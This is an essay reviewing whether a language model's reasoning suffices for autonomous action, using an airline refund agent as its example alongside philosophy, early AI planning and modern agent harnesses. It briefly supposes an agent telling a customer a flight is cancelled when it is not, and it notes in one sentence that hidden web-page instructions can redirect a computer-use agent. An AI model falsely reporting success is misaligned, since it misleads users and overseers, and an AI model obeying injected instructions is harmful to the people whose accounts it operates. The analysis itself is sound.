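# Does reasoning about actions suffice for acting? What autonomy requires beyond language understanding

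## The question and the argument

A language model is first trained to predict text, and it produces its output one token (a piece of a word) at a time. An agent is a system that chooses actions towards a goal, observes the results and chooses again. Since about 2022, developers have built agents by connecting language models to databases, web browsers, code editors and other software, so that some of the text a model produces triggers operations in that software. The models in these agents can usually describe a plan, explain its steps and predict what each step should do. Researchers disagree about whether that ability is enough for autonomous action, and some of the disagreement comes from treating claims that need different evidence as if they were the same.

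Suppose a customer asks an airline's customer service agent to cancel a flight and refund the money. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) tests language models as agents for a simulated airline with 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and a set of written rules. Under those rules, a customer who has not yet flown any part of the trip can cancel if the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or travel insurance covers the reason. The agent has to find the reservation, ask for the reason, list what it is about to do and wait for the customer to confirm. The refund then goes to the original payment method within five to seven business days.

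A language model with these rules in its prompt can explain all of that correctly and still fail the customer. Suppose the customer's plans have changed, and the ticket is economy class, four days old and uninsured. The fare allows no refund, but the booking software does not enforce the rules (the rules include a warning about this). If the agent issues a cancellation command, it goes through, and the customer loses the seat and gets no money back. Or suppose the customer first said to cancel only if a full refund was due, then spent twenty messages on dates and baggage. If the agent has lost track of that condition when it issues the command, it cancels a flight the customer wanted to keep. The command could also time out. If the agent doesn't check the booking record and tells the customer that the flight is cancelled when the reservation still stands, it has reported a false success.

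### Terms

The harness is the software between the model and the airline's database. It builds the model's prompts, stores its memory, runs its tool calls and determines when to stop. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also counts decisions about when to validate results and how to recover from failures as part of the harness. A tool call is structured text from the model that the harness executes as an operation, such as a database query. Here it might be the name of a cancellation function and a reservation number. The environment state is the set of facts that hold in the airline's systems, regardless of what the agent believes or says about them. An observation is the part of that state the agent sees after an action.

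Barres and colleagues write the relation as a transition function, T: S × A → S × O, which maps a state and an action to a new state and an observation. The agent receives only the observation. Messages and tool calls both count as actions, but a message to the customer becomes the customer's observation, while a tool call may change the database. The agent can therefore tell the customer that the flight is cancelled without cancelling it, or cancel it without telling the customer.

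A policy is the rule or learned function an agent uses to select an action based on what it has observed. Barres and colleagues also call the airline's written rules a policy, but the two are different. An agent can have the written rules in its prompt and still select actions that break them.

A system is autonomous when it sustains pursuit of a goal, choosing and revising its own actions without a person supplying the missing steps. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, define autonomy in nearly the same way, but add that the system acts under delegated authority. This addition helps with the refund case because a customer who agrees to a cancellation is granting permission, which leaves the agent's autonomy intact, whereas a customer who has to remind the agent to look up the fare is supplying a missing step.

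### The argument

The case against sufficiency has two substantive premises and a principle to join them.

1. Autonomous action requires certain functions: keeping information about the task from one step to the next, choosing actions in the light of what the environment permits, carrying the steps out, and finding out what they did.
2. Linguistic competence, meaning the ability to describe, explain and predict actions in text, does not by itself include those functions.
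3. An ability that leaves out something a task requires is not sufficient for the task.
4. So linguistic competence is not sufficient for autonomous action.

The inference is valid, and premise 3 is hard to dispute. Premise 1 seems fairly safe if autonomy means *sustained* pursuit of a goal. A refund that involves a lookup, a condition, a confirmation and a hard-to-reverse command needs both memory and checking, though a single command in an environment that tolerates errors may need neither. Most of the dispute is about premise 2, particularly the words "by itself".

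Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) make a recent version of the argument in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*. They write that to act over multiple steps, a system must identify the current state of its environment, represent how events depend on one another in time and cause, test whether an action's preconditions hold, and estimate the states that could follow. For the refund, the system must establish the fare and the booking time, recognise that the refund depends on the cancellation, check the four conditions, and work out whether the customer will get the money after losing the seat. They argue that text prediction can encode facts and plausible continuations without establishing "a dependable connection among symbols, observations, actions, and consequences". They draw on Bender and Koller's distinction between linguistic form and grounding in the external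 world, and on LeCun's proposal to build autonomous systems around a world model, a representation that predicts how each action will change the state of the environment.

The claim is only that text prediction does not *by itself* establish the connection, so a particular model may still have acquired it, from text or from later training. Salman and colleagues cite evidence that models often have not, including PlanBench, a set of planning problems on which language models lost track of preconditions and state changes. But PlanBench dates from 2022, and its early results concern models several generations old. Their own experiment does not test the model alone, because it compares two complete agents with harnesses, OpenClaw and NanoBot, which fully completed 31% and 25% of 100 tasks, respectively. They also grant that external memory, state tracking, search and checks after each action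 can compensate for weaknesses in the model, so their practical question is about the model and the harness combined.

Zhu and Cai give a reason for premise 2 that would still hold if models improved. They accept that better reasoning helps an agent with tasks such as choosing subgoals and filling in the arguments of a tool call, but it does not determine what the tool has permission to do, how faithful the observation is, or whether the effect on the outside system was correct. For example, whether a reservation is cancelled is a fact about the airline's database, which has to be checked however well the model reasons about refunds.

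### Three versions of the claim

Taken as a claim about concepts, the conclusion is that reasoning is not acting. Correctly explaining how to cancel a flight doesn't cancel it. Experiments have little bearing on this claim, but it could be challenged by an analysis on which deciding to do something, or writing a command that a machine will execute, is already an action. The second possibility is serious because an agent gets things done by writing tool calls. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) adopts a definition from Kenton and colleagues, on which a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. Suppose the airline changed its software so that the cancellation command released the seat but no longer triggered the refund. An agent in Kenton's sense would start doing something else, so a system that kept reciting the old steps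 would not qualify. Even so, the conceptual claim is modest, since explaining and cancelling could be distinct even if every good explainer were also good at cancelling.

The architectural version concerns the parts a system needs in order to act. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data, such as a language model) as a stateless inference engine, which takes a prompt, returns a response and retains nothing. An agent embeds such a model in a loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting that accumulates state. The relevant evidence comes from removing a component and seeing what the system can still do. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, does this for coding agents by reasoning rather than experiment. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops, and without tools it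 can neither read nor change anything outside its prompt. The exercise is deliberately definitional and measures no performance, but it is hard to see how measuring a bare model could give a different result. It remains open how much the missing parts matter if a programmer can add them in an afternoon.

On the empirical version, current systems fail because these functions are absent or weak. A failure rate is poor evidence for this, since an agent may fail because it never looked up the fare, because it misread the rules, because the simulated customer misbehaved, or because the answer key is wrong. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a Princeton page on the predecessor of the airline test described above, lists known faults in grading or specification for 24 of the 50 tasks. Better evidence would come from examining what information the agent had when it failed, or from adding one function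 while holding the model fixed and seeing whether the failures go away.

In *T1-Bench*, Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) show at least that a model can converse well without completing its task. They had one language model grade other models' customer-service conversations for helpfulness and coherence, and separately checked the tool calls against a reference. GPT-5.4 scored 4.81 and 4.98 out of 5 on these measures, but its estimated chance of passing the same task in all three of three attempts was 21%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.98 and 4.97, with a 34% chance. In one run, the smaller GPT-5.4-nano took "Washington" to mean the state, spent 21 of its 25 turns on the mistake and completed only 2 of 13 required tool calls, yet the grader gave it 4.67. The pass criterion is strict. An agent must reproduce every reference call and its exact output, so one that served the customer in a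 different way could fail. The percentages also don't show which function was missing.

*ACCORD* (2026) looks more closely at causes, examining 30 failed attempts by a GPT-5-mini agent in each of two simulated environments, ALFWorld (household tasks in text) and AppWorld (everyday apps). In 8 of the ALFWorld failures and 11 of the AppWorld failures, the agent tried to change something before it had the information it needed, as in the example of the refund made without a fare lookup. In some cases it had found a note or document but did not read it, and wrote code for a format it had assumed. The samples are small, though, and most of the failures were of other kinds. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) suggests another source of failure. In small text-based grid worlds, models often represented the relevant state more reliably than their behaviour reflected. If that holds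 more widely, some agents fail even though the model already contains the right information, but the measurements do not identify the cause of each failure.

### Two replies

Some defenders of language models deny premise 2 because they think a model can learn the functions. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that human writing is already a product of control. It is full of procedures, conventions and corrected errors that an agent would otherwise have to discover with great effort. Further training can add to this. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that learns to predict the next observation from the interaction history and the agent's current action, across seven domains that include web browsing and the command line. On this approach, predicting what a booking system will return is another case of text prediction.

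The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton rejected the general idea in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutton argued that someone who predicts what will happen and then sees the result has a ground truth to learn from, whereas a language model in conversation makes no prediction about what comes next. Patel objected that one can ask the model what a user might say. That does not fully answer Sutton, because the model cannot learn from a guess that nobody compares with the outcome. Qwen-AgentWorld answers him better because it is trained to predict the observation that the environment returned.

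Training has had only partial success so far. *GroundAct* (2025) reports tests of 15 models on inferring from the environment state whether an action is feasible. Fine-tuning taught models to execute actions, but not to infer the limits of their own capabilities. A learned prediction also can't replace an observation. A model may correctly predict that cancellation commands nearly always succeed, but that doesn't establish whether a particular customer's command succeeded after it timed out.

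The other reply accepts premise 2 but doubts that it matters much, because the harness can supply what the model lacks. A database can store the customer's condition for as long as necessary, and a few lines of code can reread the booking record after every cancellation. *Mingbird* (2026) reports that the same four-billion-parameter model succeeded on 75.6% of 164 retail and airline tasks from τ²-Bench with the Mingbird harness, and on 56.1% with another harness, opencode. The exact margin should be treated with some caution, because each task had a single run and the comparison comes from Mingbird's own developers. A difference of this kind supports the original argument as well as the reply, because if changing only the software raises the success rate, the better software was supplying something that the model had not.

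*Critique of Agent Model* (2026) resists this second reply on principle. It holds that true agency requires *internalized* structures for goals, decision-making, self-regulation and learning, so a memory kept in someone else's database would not count. That may be defensible as a theory of agency, but it is stricter than autonomy as defined above, and the airline's customer has no reason to care whether the fare was stored inside or outside the model. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* raises the more practical worry that whatever the harness holds must reach the model through a narrow channel of text, and that small changes in the format of that text can materially change behaviour.

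"Sufficient" therefore needs a qualifier. A model would be *sufficient alone* if it could secure the refund with only its text output. No model can, and few people who build agents suppose otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the harness as what turns a stateless text-completion engine into a stateful agent. But the definition also leaves reasoning entirely to the model and has the harness accept the model's outputs without re-evaluating them. This is closer to the assumption that critics attribute to agent designs. One such critique, Perrier and Bennett's position paper *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025), finds little research on how the nature of language models affects the classical properties of agents.

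A model is *sufficient with an ordinary harness* if it can do the job given general-purpose software that provides a loop, tools, note storage, retries, and perhaps a standing instruction to reread any record the model has changed. The same harness would work for a hotel or a parts warehouse as well as an airline. A developer could instead write the four cancellation conditions into code and block every command that violates them. The agent would then stop cancelling ineligible tickets, but only because a person had supplied the missing step in advance. The line between the two kinds of harness is not sharp, and a success rate is of little use to the argument until one knows which kind the agent used.

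## Planning and acting in philosophy and early AI

The question of whether reasoning can produce action is much older than language models, and some early AI programs adopted a philosopher's answer almost unchanged. In *De Motu Animalium, Chapter 7*, Aristotle asks why thinking sometimes leads to action and sometimes does not. Someone who grasps the two premises of a proof also grasps its conclusion, a further truth, but in practical reasoning, he writes, the two premises produce an action. For example, a man who thinks that every man ought to walk, and that he is a man, walks at once. Philosophers call this pattern the practical syllogism.

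On this account, the premises of action concern the good and the possible, so the man needs some view of what is worth doing and what he can do. Desire is the immediate cause of his movement, and he acts only if nothing prevents him.

Another of Aristotle's examples fits the pattern less well. A man needs a covering, a coat is a covering, and what he needs he ought to make, so he must make a coat. Aristotle calls this conclusion an action, though it reads like a judgement, and the man still has to work back to something he can do first. Elizabeth Anscombe and Martha Nussbaum took Aristotle to mean that the conclusion is the action itself, while other readers think that deliberation ends in a judgement and the action comes afterwards. Price (2016), in *Choice and Action in Aristotle*, argues that a person chooses *to do* something rather than *that* something be so. *Practical Syllogism in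 Context. De Motu 7 and Zoology* points out that *De Motu Animalium* is about how animals move, so it may be a poor guide to logic, and denies that logical connections between propositions are enough to explain why the action follows.

Whatever Aristotle meant, the philosopher John Broome argues that reasoning cannot end in a bodily action, because acting takes physical ability as well as reasoning ability. The closest reasoning can get is an intention. Suppose a woman decides to leave a room but finds the door locked. For Broome, her reasoning was complete and only the leaving failed. Someone who thinks reasoning can end in action can reply that the lock interrupted her reasoning. The dispute seems to be largely about where reasoning stops, since both sides agree that she can't leave unless the door opens. The airline agent whose cancellation command times out is in a similar position, except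 that it may not find out that its action failed.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In a 1945 lecture and then in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that a person acts intelligently by first considering a truth and then applying it. He distinguished knowing *that* something is the case from knowing *how* to do something, and supported the distinction with a regress argument. People can consider a rule well or badly. If every intelligent act required first considering a rule, then considering that rule intelligently would require first considering another, and no intelligent act could ever begin.

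Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. To know how to ride a bicycle is to know, of some way of riding, that it is a way for oneself to ride. They think the regress argument fails because people can use what they know without first considering it. Someone who turns a doorknob uses the knowledge that turning it opens the door, without reciting it first. But a person who has only watched a cyclist may also know that the cyclist's way of riding is a way to ride. To exclude this case, Stanley and Williamson require that the rider know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which they connect with dispositions to behave in certain ways. Critics have objected that this requirement brings back Ryle's distinction under another name.

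On either account, someone can describe a procedure correctly without being able to carry it out. Ryle would say the description shows the wrong kind of knowledge, while on the rival account the speaker may know the right fact in the wrong way. Stanley and Williamson even allow that a pianist who has lost her arms still knows how to play. The regress threatens a program that must look up an explicit rule before each step. It is much less clear that it threatens a neural network, because training can change what a network does without adding a rule for it to consult.

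### Intentions and when to reconsider them

In Broome's account, reasoning ends in an intention. Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), was more interested in what an intention does afterwards. People have limited time to think and have to coordinate today's choices with next week's. For Bratman, an intention is a commitment that persists unless the person has reason to reconsider, and it limits what she deliberates about in the meantime. A woman who intends to fly to Boston on Tuesday has to work out how to reach the airport, and she can turn down a Tuesday lunch in Chicago without weighing its merits.

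Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, put this account into logic by stating when an agent can drop a goal, chiefly when it believes it has achieved the goal or never can. They took three roles for intention from Bratman. An agent that intends something has to find a way to do it, rule out conflicting options, and keep track of whether its attempts succeed. Because the third role makes tracking outcomes part of intending, an agent that issues a cancellation command and never checks the booking again would, on this view, fall short of intending the cancellation.

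Programmers turned the account into belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes one called OASIS, which estimated when aircraft would arrive and put them in order for landing. It was then being tested at Sydney airport. Its beliefs were its stored information about the environment, which needed constant updating because the wind could change unpredictably and the system received only spot readings from some aircraft. Its desires were its objectives, which could conflict, such as landing particular flights at particular minutes and landing as many aircraft as possible.

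Rao and Georgeff argue that a system needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires. Under decision theory, it would recompute its best choice whenever the situation changed. This takes time, and if the system is guiding aircraft, the wind may shift again during the calculation. A conventional program would carry its first choice through to the end and might guide an aircraft towards a landing slot that no longer made sense. So the system stores its chosen course of action as an intention, keeps to it by default, and reconsiders when something significant changes. In the usual belief-desire-intention (BDI) loop, the program observes, updates its beliefs, decides whether to reconsider, makes a new plan if the old one is no longer sound, and executes the next step.

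Agents can follow different rules for when to give up an intention. A *blindly committed* agent rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with what it has set out to do. A *single-minded* agent lets its beliefs change and drops commitments accordingly, and an *open-minded* agent also does so when its desires change. In the case of the customer who wanted to cancel only for a full refund, a blindly committed agent would go ahead even after reading that the fare was non-refundable. A single-minded agent would stop at that point, but only an open-minded agent would stop because the customer had decided to travel after all.

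In 1991, David Kinny and Georgeff tested how often an agent should reconsider its plans. They used Tileworld, a simulated grid on which the agent pushes tiles into holes that appear and disappear. Agents that frequently reconsidered did better than those that seldom did when the grid changed fast, but worse when it changed slowly. Rao and Georgeff's solution also assumes that the system can detect significant changes instantly, which is a lot to assume of an agent that must take an action for every lookup.

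The underlying problem affects any system whose thinking takes time, whether or not it uses logic. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give the extreme case of a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, complains that recent work on "agentic AI" gives new names to old ideas about agents and overlooks decades of research on them. The complaint is mainly about terminology, but it has some practical importance because a developer can put a language model in a loop of reasoning and acting without deciding when the agent should abandon a plan.

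### The advice taker and Shakey

At a conference in December 1958, John McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker, which would work out what to do by deduction from sentences. The one worked example in McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, has a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program starts from premises such as at(I, desk), at(car, home) and want(at(I, airport)), with rules about where one can walk and drive. The premise that produces action is

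x, canachult(x, prog(y, z), w), want(w) → do(y)

If situation x holds, doing y and then z in x would ultimately bring about w, and the agent wants w, then the agent should do y. From these premises the program deduces do(go(desk, car, walking)), and a "deduce and obey" routine carries it out.

Russell and Subramanian identify this kind of deduction with the practical syllogism. It is closer to Broome's version than to Aristotle's, because it ends in a sentence and a separate routine acts on it. In the same way, a language model writes a tool call and its harness executes it.

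The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel attacked McCarthy's proposal in *Discussion of the Paper*. He doubted that the conclusion followed, since the man might take a taxi or cancel his flight, and noted that the example left out time. He mainly asked how a machine with millions of stored facts would pick out the few that mattered. McCarthy granted that practical problems would need a more complex model. He said he had never meant to allow "one to deduce one's way to the airport" and that the intended conclusion was the instruction to walk to the car. But his example stops at that instruction. It includes a routine that answers "where am I" before the man sets off, but the program never uses it again to check that he reached the car.

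Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed from 1966 to 1972, made that omission hard to ignore. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) describes a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera and a range-finder, that pushed large boxes between rooms. Its planner, STRIPS, described each action by its preconditions, the statements it would make true and the statements it would remove. STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions that would make the goal true in its model of the rooms. When Shakey carried out the sequence, the result often differed from the plan. Most earlier work on problem solving had dealt with chess, puzzles and theorem proving, where researchers could assume that an action does what its description says.

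The remedy was a second program, PLANEX1. In *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, Fikes (1971) explains how it derives, for each point in the plan, the smallest set of statements that must be true for the rest of the plan to work. He calls these sets kernels. The final kernel contains the statements that prove the goal. Each earlier kernel contains what the next step needs, plus any statements in the following kernel that the step won't make true. Before every action, PLANEX1 tests the kernels in reverse order, starting with the final one. If the final kernel is true, the task is complete. Otherwise, the program executes the step that follows the latest true kernel. If no kernel is true, it sends the problem back to STRIPS.

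Fikes predicts how the robot would behave when it must push three boxes together and its model contains three mistakes. The first box is already beside the second, an unrecorded box stands in the way, and a door listed as open is shut. The robot bumps into the unrecorded box, photographs it and adds it to the model. PLANEX1 then repeats the step by a new route. The robot arrives, touches nothing, takes another picture and corrects the position of the first box. The goal of the second step is now true, so PLANEX1 skips that step. At the shut door no kernel holds, so STRIPS plans a route through a third room. In this predicted run, a single test handles retries, unnecessary steps and replanning.

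Fikes and Nilsson acknowledge that the monitor takes the robot's sensor reports as given, so it doesn't allow for errors in them or look again when it can't tell whether a statement is true. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, writes that a robot must be able to monitor its execution of a plan if its software cannot fully model its environment. This reason for monitoring does not depend on STRIPS or on logic, and it also applies to software that uses an airline's booking system, which can time out.

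### The frame problem

STRIPS also needed a way to represent what an action leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules. Painting an object a colour gives it that colour, and moving an object to a place puts it there. Suppose someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. A person would conclude that the object is blue and in the garden, but the two rules imply only that it is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

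One can add a rule that moving leaves colour unchanged and another that painting leaves position unchanged. This takes almost one rule for every pair of an action and a property, so 50 actions and 200 properties would need nearly 10,000 rules. Fikes and Nilsson avoided the extra rules by assuming that an action changes only what its description lists. They later called their solution "vague and flawed", and logicians took many years to make the idea precise. The narrow problem is now more or less solved. It concerned only programs that represent change in formal logic, and a language model does not need such rules.

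Philosophers including Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor broadened the frame problem into a question about relevance. Suppose a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and updates the cup's position in its records. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too, so the robot needs to know to reconsider the spoon but not the room's temperature. Checking every stored fact takes too long, and checking only the relevant ones requires a way to identify them, which is the same problem Bar-Hillel raised about premises. Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules of relevance lead to a regress, because applying them depends on the context, and recognising the context requires further rules.

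Dreyfus's regress argument targets explicit rules. A language model may do much better because it has learned a great deal about cups and spoons from text, but it still has to keep its account of the situation up to date. An agent that moves a passenger to a later flight has to infer that the seat assignment may have changed and that the passenger's name has not. The wider problem therefore remains after the move away from logic, but it becomes a question of how often the agent gets such inferences right, which experiments can measure.

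### Attacks on planning

By the mid-1980s some researchers had concluded that planning itself was the problem. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system, and published the results in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). The help system compared users' actions with a stored plan of what they should do. It could detect only actions that changed the state of the copier, such as pressing a button. When a user's mistake matched a correct step in some other procedure, the system kept giving instructions without detecting the mistake, and the user did not notice it at first either. Suchman concluded that people use plans as a resource when they act, but that plans do not determine what they do. She compared this to canoeing down rapids, where a plan helps beforehand but the canoeist relies on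 skill during the descent.

Philip Agre and David Chapman built Pengi to show how much a program could do without a plan. It played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi tracked things by their current role, such as the bee chasing the penguin, and reacted to what it found on the screen without modeling the whole board. Another motive for this kind of work was the amount of computation planning requires. *hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* cites Chapman's 1987 proof as a reason researchers turned to reactive systems, which monitor a changing environment and respond at once. The proof concerns planners that search through formal descriptions of actions. A language model that writes a plan in a single pass avoids the computation this search requires, but its plan lacks the proof STRIPS provided that each step's preconditions would hold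 if the model of the world was right.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots from layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors fairly directly to motors. One layer could make a robot avoid obstacles while another made it explore. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, collected soda cans from people's offices. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot should look again instead of consulting a stored description that may be out of date. The advice applies to any agent that keeps a description, including a language model whose prompt contains a fare it looked up an hour ago. But it does not justify storing nothing, because checking the booking database again will not recover a condition that the customer stated twenty messages earlier. Dreyfus sympathised with Brooks's approach but thought that his early robots "finesse rather than solve the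 frame problem".

Many designers responded by combining the two approaches. In a typical three-layer architecture, the bottom layer runs fast control loops, the top layer plans, and the middle layer selects skills, monitors them and switches between them. James Firby and Erann Gat developed well-known versions. *Methods for deciding what to do next and learning* describes the same aim, an agent that improvises reactions and also makes plans for explicit goals. In May 1999, NASA's Remote Agent program briefly controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft, using a planner combined with an execution system and a fault-diagnosis system. These hybrids suggest that the critics correctly saw how much a planner leaves out but overestimated how often agents could do without one.

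### The actor's view

Fifteen years later, the leading planning researchers Ghallab, Nau and Traverso still thought their field had its priorities wrong. In *The actor's view of automated planning and acting* (2014), they wrote that it had produced many planners but very few "actors", their term for systems that deliberate while they act. One of their examples is a system for managing the port of Bremen, which had over 120,000 storage places for cars. The overall plan is always to unload, unpack, store, wait for an order, treat and deliver. Anyone can write this plan by hand, so a planner that generated it would be of no use. The hard part is turning "store" into particular operations when a car may be damaged, a storage area may be full, or the gate may refuse a ship's request to unload.

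Their other illustration is a traveller going from Trento in Italy to Canberra. She books the long flight in advance but leaves open where to eat in Milan and how to find the bus in Sydney, because she is confident she can settle those on the way. If a delay in Hong Kong makes her miss the last connection, she has to revise the plan. They propose that an actor should leave its plan partial as long as the possible mistakes would be less of a burden than the extra information gathering and planning needed to avoid them. By that standard, the airline agent can leave the wording of its confirmation message until later, but it has to look up the fare before it cancels, because cancelling is hard to undo.

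An actor needs two kinds of model. *Descriptive* models give the conditions and effects of an action, and the actor uses them to choose what to do. *Operational* models specify how to perform the action in a given context. Ghallab and colleagues call these "know-what" and "know-how", which is close to Ryle's distinction turned into a software specification. The actor also has to compare its predictions with its observations, diagnose any difference and recover. Nau, Ghallab and Traverso insist in a follow-up, *Blended Planning and Acting*, that this is more than alternating between planning and execution.

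Some of Ghallab and colleagues' complaints apply only to the planners of the time, which used very abstract descriptions of actions and often assumed that every relevant fact was stated in the model or derivable from it. A language model can suggest ways to carry out "take the train" that no programmer has listed. But the Bremen example doesn't depend on how the planner works, because the plan is correct from the start and all the difficulty is in carrying it out. The paper argues from examples and reports no experiment, so its further claim that the neglect of acting explains why industry adopted so little planning software remains a conjecture. Ghallab and colleagues also concede that some machines, such as robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, need no deliberation because engineers, wisely in their view, removed the hard problems from the environment in advance, much as a developer does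 when writing an airline's four cancellation conditions into code.

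## How a language model is made into an agent

Ghallab and colleagues had asked for systems that deliberate while they act. In October 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting"), a simple way to get something like this from a language model. Most later agents build on it. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven agent harnesses, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found a variation on ReAct's loop in every one.

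### One cycle of the loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) begins with an ordinary agent. At step t, the agent's context, c<sub>t</sub> = (o<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, …, o<sub>t−1</sub>, a<sub>t−1</sub>, o<sub>t</sub>), lists everything it has observed and done so far. Its policy, π(a<sub>t</sub> | c<sub>t</sub>), uses that context to select the next action. The paper then expands the set of possible actions from A, which contains what the agent can do in its environment, to A ∪ L, where L contains all possible text.

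An action from L is a *thought*. It is added to the context, so later choices can depend on it, but it doesn't change the environment or return an observation. For the airline agent, "the refund depends on the fare, so I need to look up the fare" is a thought, and looking up the fare is an action from A.

Yao (2023), in *ReAct Prompting*, published the code for the experiments. In one of them a model answers questions by searching Wikipedia, and the loop takes about thirty lines. In outline:

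```
context = instructions + examples + question     # harness
repeat up to 7 times:                            # harness
    text = model(context)                        # model writes thought + action
    cut text where an observation would begin    # harness
    thought, action = parse(text)                # harness
    if parsing fails, request the action alone   # harness, then model
    result = execute(action)                     # harness sends, environment responds
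    context += thought + action + result         # harness
    if action is "finish": stop                  # model chooses, harness stops
if the model never finished: submit no answer    # harness
```

The cut in the fourth line is where the harness stops the model after a search and inserts what Wikipedia returned. A language model continues text, and the most likely continuation after a search is a search result, so without the cut the model could invent one.

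In an airline agent, the model's first pass might produce a thought about the fare and a call to look up the reservation. The harness runs the query and adds the record to the context as text, which is the only way the fare details reach the second pass. The record shows that the ticket is economy class and uninsured, so on that pass the model can generate a reply telling the customer that no refund is due.

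Yao and colleagues tested the loop with Google's PaLM-540B. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, the model succeeded in 71% of games with the best ReAct prompt and 45% with the best prompt without thoughts. It succeeded in 53% when its thoughts were limited to describing the surroundings and what remained to be done. So reasoning in text seems to have helped the model act.

Acting also helped the model reason, though less consistently. The model judged 61% of factual claims correctly with the loop, against 56% by reasoning alone. On questions that combine several Wikipedia articles, it did slightly worse with the loop, 27% against 29%. But when Yao and colleagues checked samples of the wrong answers to those questions by hand, they attributed 56% of the failures without the loop to invented facts or reasoning, and none of the failures with it.

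### Model, harness, environment and user

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define such an agent as a language model plus a harness. Zhu and Cai think this leaves out too much, and describe a *configured system*:

S = (M, H, E, U)

M is the model. H is the harness, including its memory, tool descriptions, retry rules, credentials and any software that verifies results. E is the environment, which determines what the agent can observe, which actions are possible and what follows from them. U is the user or institution that sets the objective and delegates the authority to pursue it. People who are affected but delegated nothing, such as a companion on the same reservation, fall outside the system. (Barres and colleagues used the letter S for states of the environment, which here belong to E.)

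The notation is mainly useful for identifying what a result measures. A success rate describes the whole combination, so it can rise without any improvement in the model. This happens if a developer rewords the booking tool's error messages, which are part of H, and the agent then completes more refunds.

U is awkward in the refund case because it doesn't distinguish the airline, which gives the agent access to its database, from the customer, who gives it permission to cancel. The two may want different things. When the agent cancels an ineligible ticket at the customer's request, it has the customer's authority but not the airline's.

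Zhu and Cai also separate three kinds of improvement that people tend to describe as greater autonomy. An agent can get better at *selecting actions* with the tools it already has, for example by looking up the fare before it cancels a booking. Better reasoning helps most with this kind of improvement. The agent's *action coverage* widens if a developer gives it a new tool, such as one for issuing travel vouchers. *Assurance* improves when authorisation, verification, containment and recovery become more reliable, for example when the booking software starts to reject ineligible cancellations.

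In the literature they reviewed, up to August 2026, Zhu and Cai found the first two better documented than assurance, though this is a judgement about representative systems and not a measurement across the field. They also point out that assurance can lag behind the others. A tool that controls any application by mouse and keyboard greatly widens coverage, but an attacker can redirect it by hiding instructions in a web page. A modest coding agent whose work goes through automated tests may be easier to verify than a stronger model that operates somebody's account through mouse clicks.

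### The Cartesian cut

As the comments in the pseudocode show, the model writes text and ordinary software does everything else. In *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (April 2026), Tim Sainburg and Caleb Weinreb name this boundary after Descartes's division between mind and body. They use the name to describe software and make no claim about minds.

They compare language-model agents with brains, in which prediction developed inside systems of control. Reflexes in the spinal cord and brainstem keep an animal upright and breathing. The cerebellum corrects movements from the errors they produce, and the cortex adjusts these older systems without replacing them. Developers of language-model agents work in the opposite order, first training a predictor on records of human activity and then adding control from outside. The harness determines which tools exist, what counts as success, when to stop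 and how to recover from errors. All of this has to reach the model through a narrow channel of text, and the model can affect the environment only by writing something the harness can parse.

The division between the model and the harness concerns which one controls what while the system runs, so a different training method does not remove it. Even if a developer trains the model by trial and error with real tools, the division remains as long as the harness controls the permissions, the memory format and the rules for retrying.

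Sainburg and Weinreb see advantages in this arrangement beyond what the model gains from training on human writing. The model can use tools for work they do more reliably, for instance by writing a program for an interpreter to run. Because the model issues every action as text, developers can log it, block it or confine it to a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. They can often change these controls without retraining the model.

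The same boundary also creates liabilities. One is sensitivity to wording and format, which *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports for ReAct. In ALFWorld, even using synonyms in the worked examples affected performance. The paper attributes ReAct's success mainly to the close resemblance between the examples and the test tasks, and finds that interleaving thoughts with actions was not the cause. This weakens the explanation that Yao and colleagues gave for their 71%. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may depend much less on examples.

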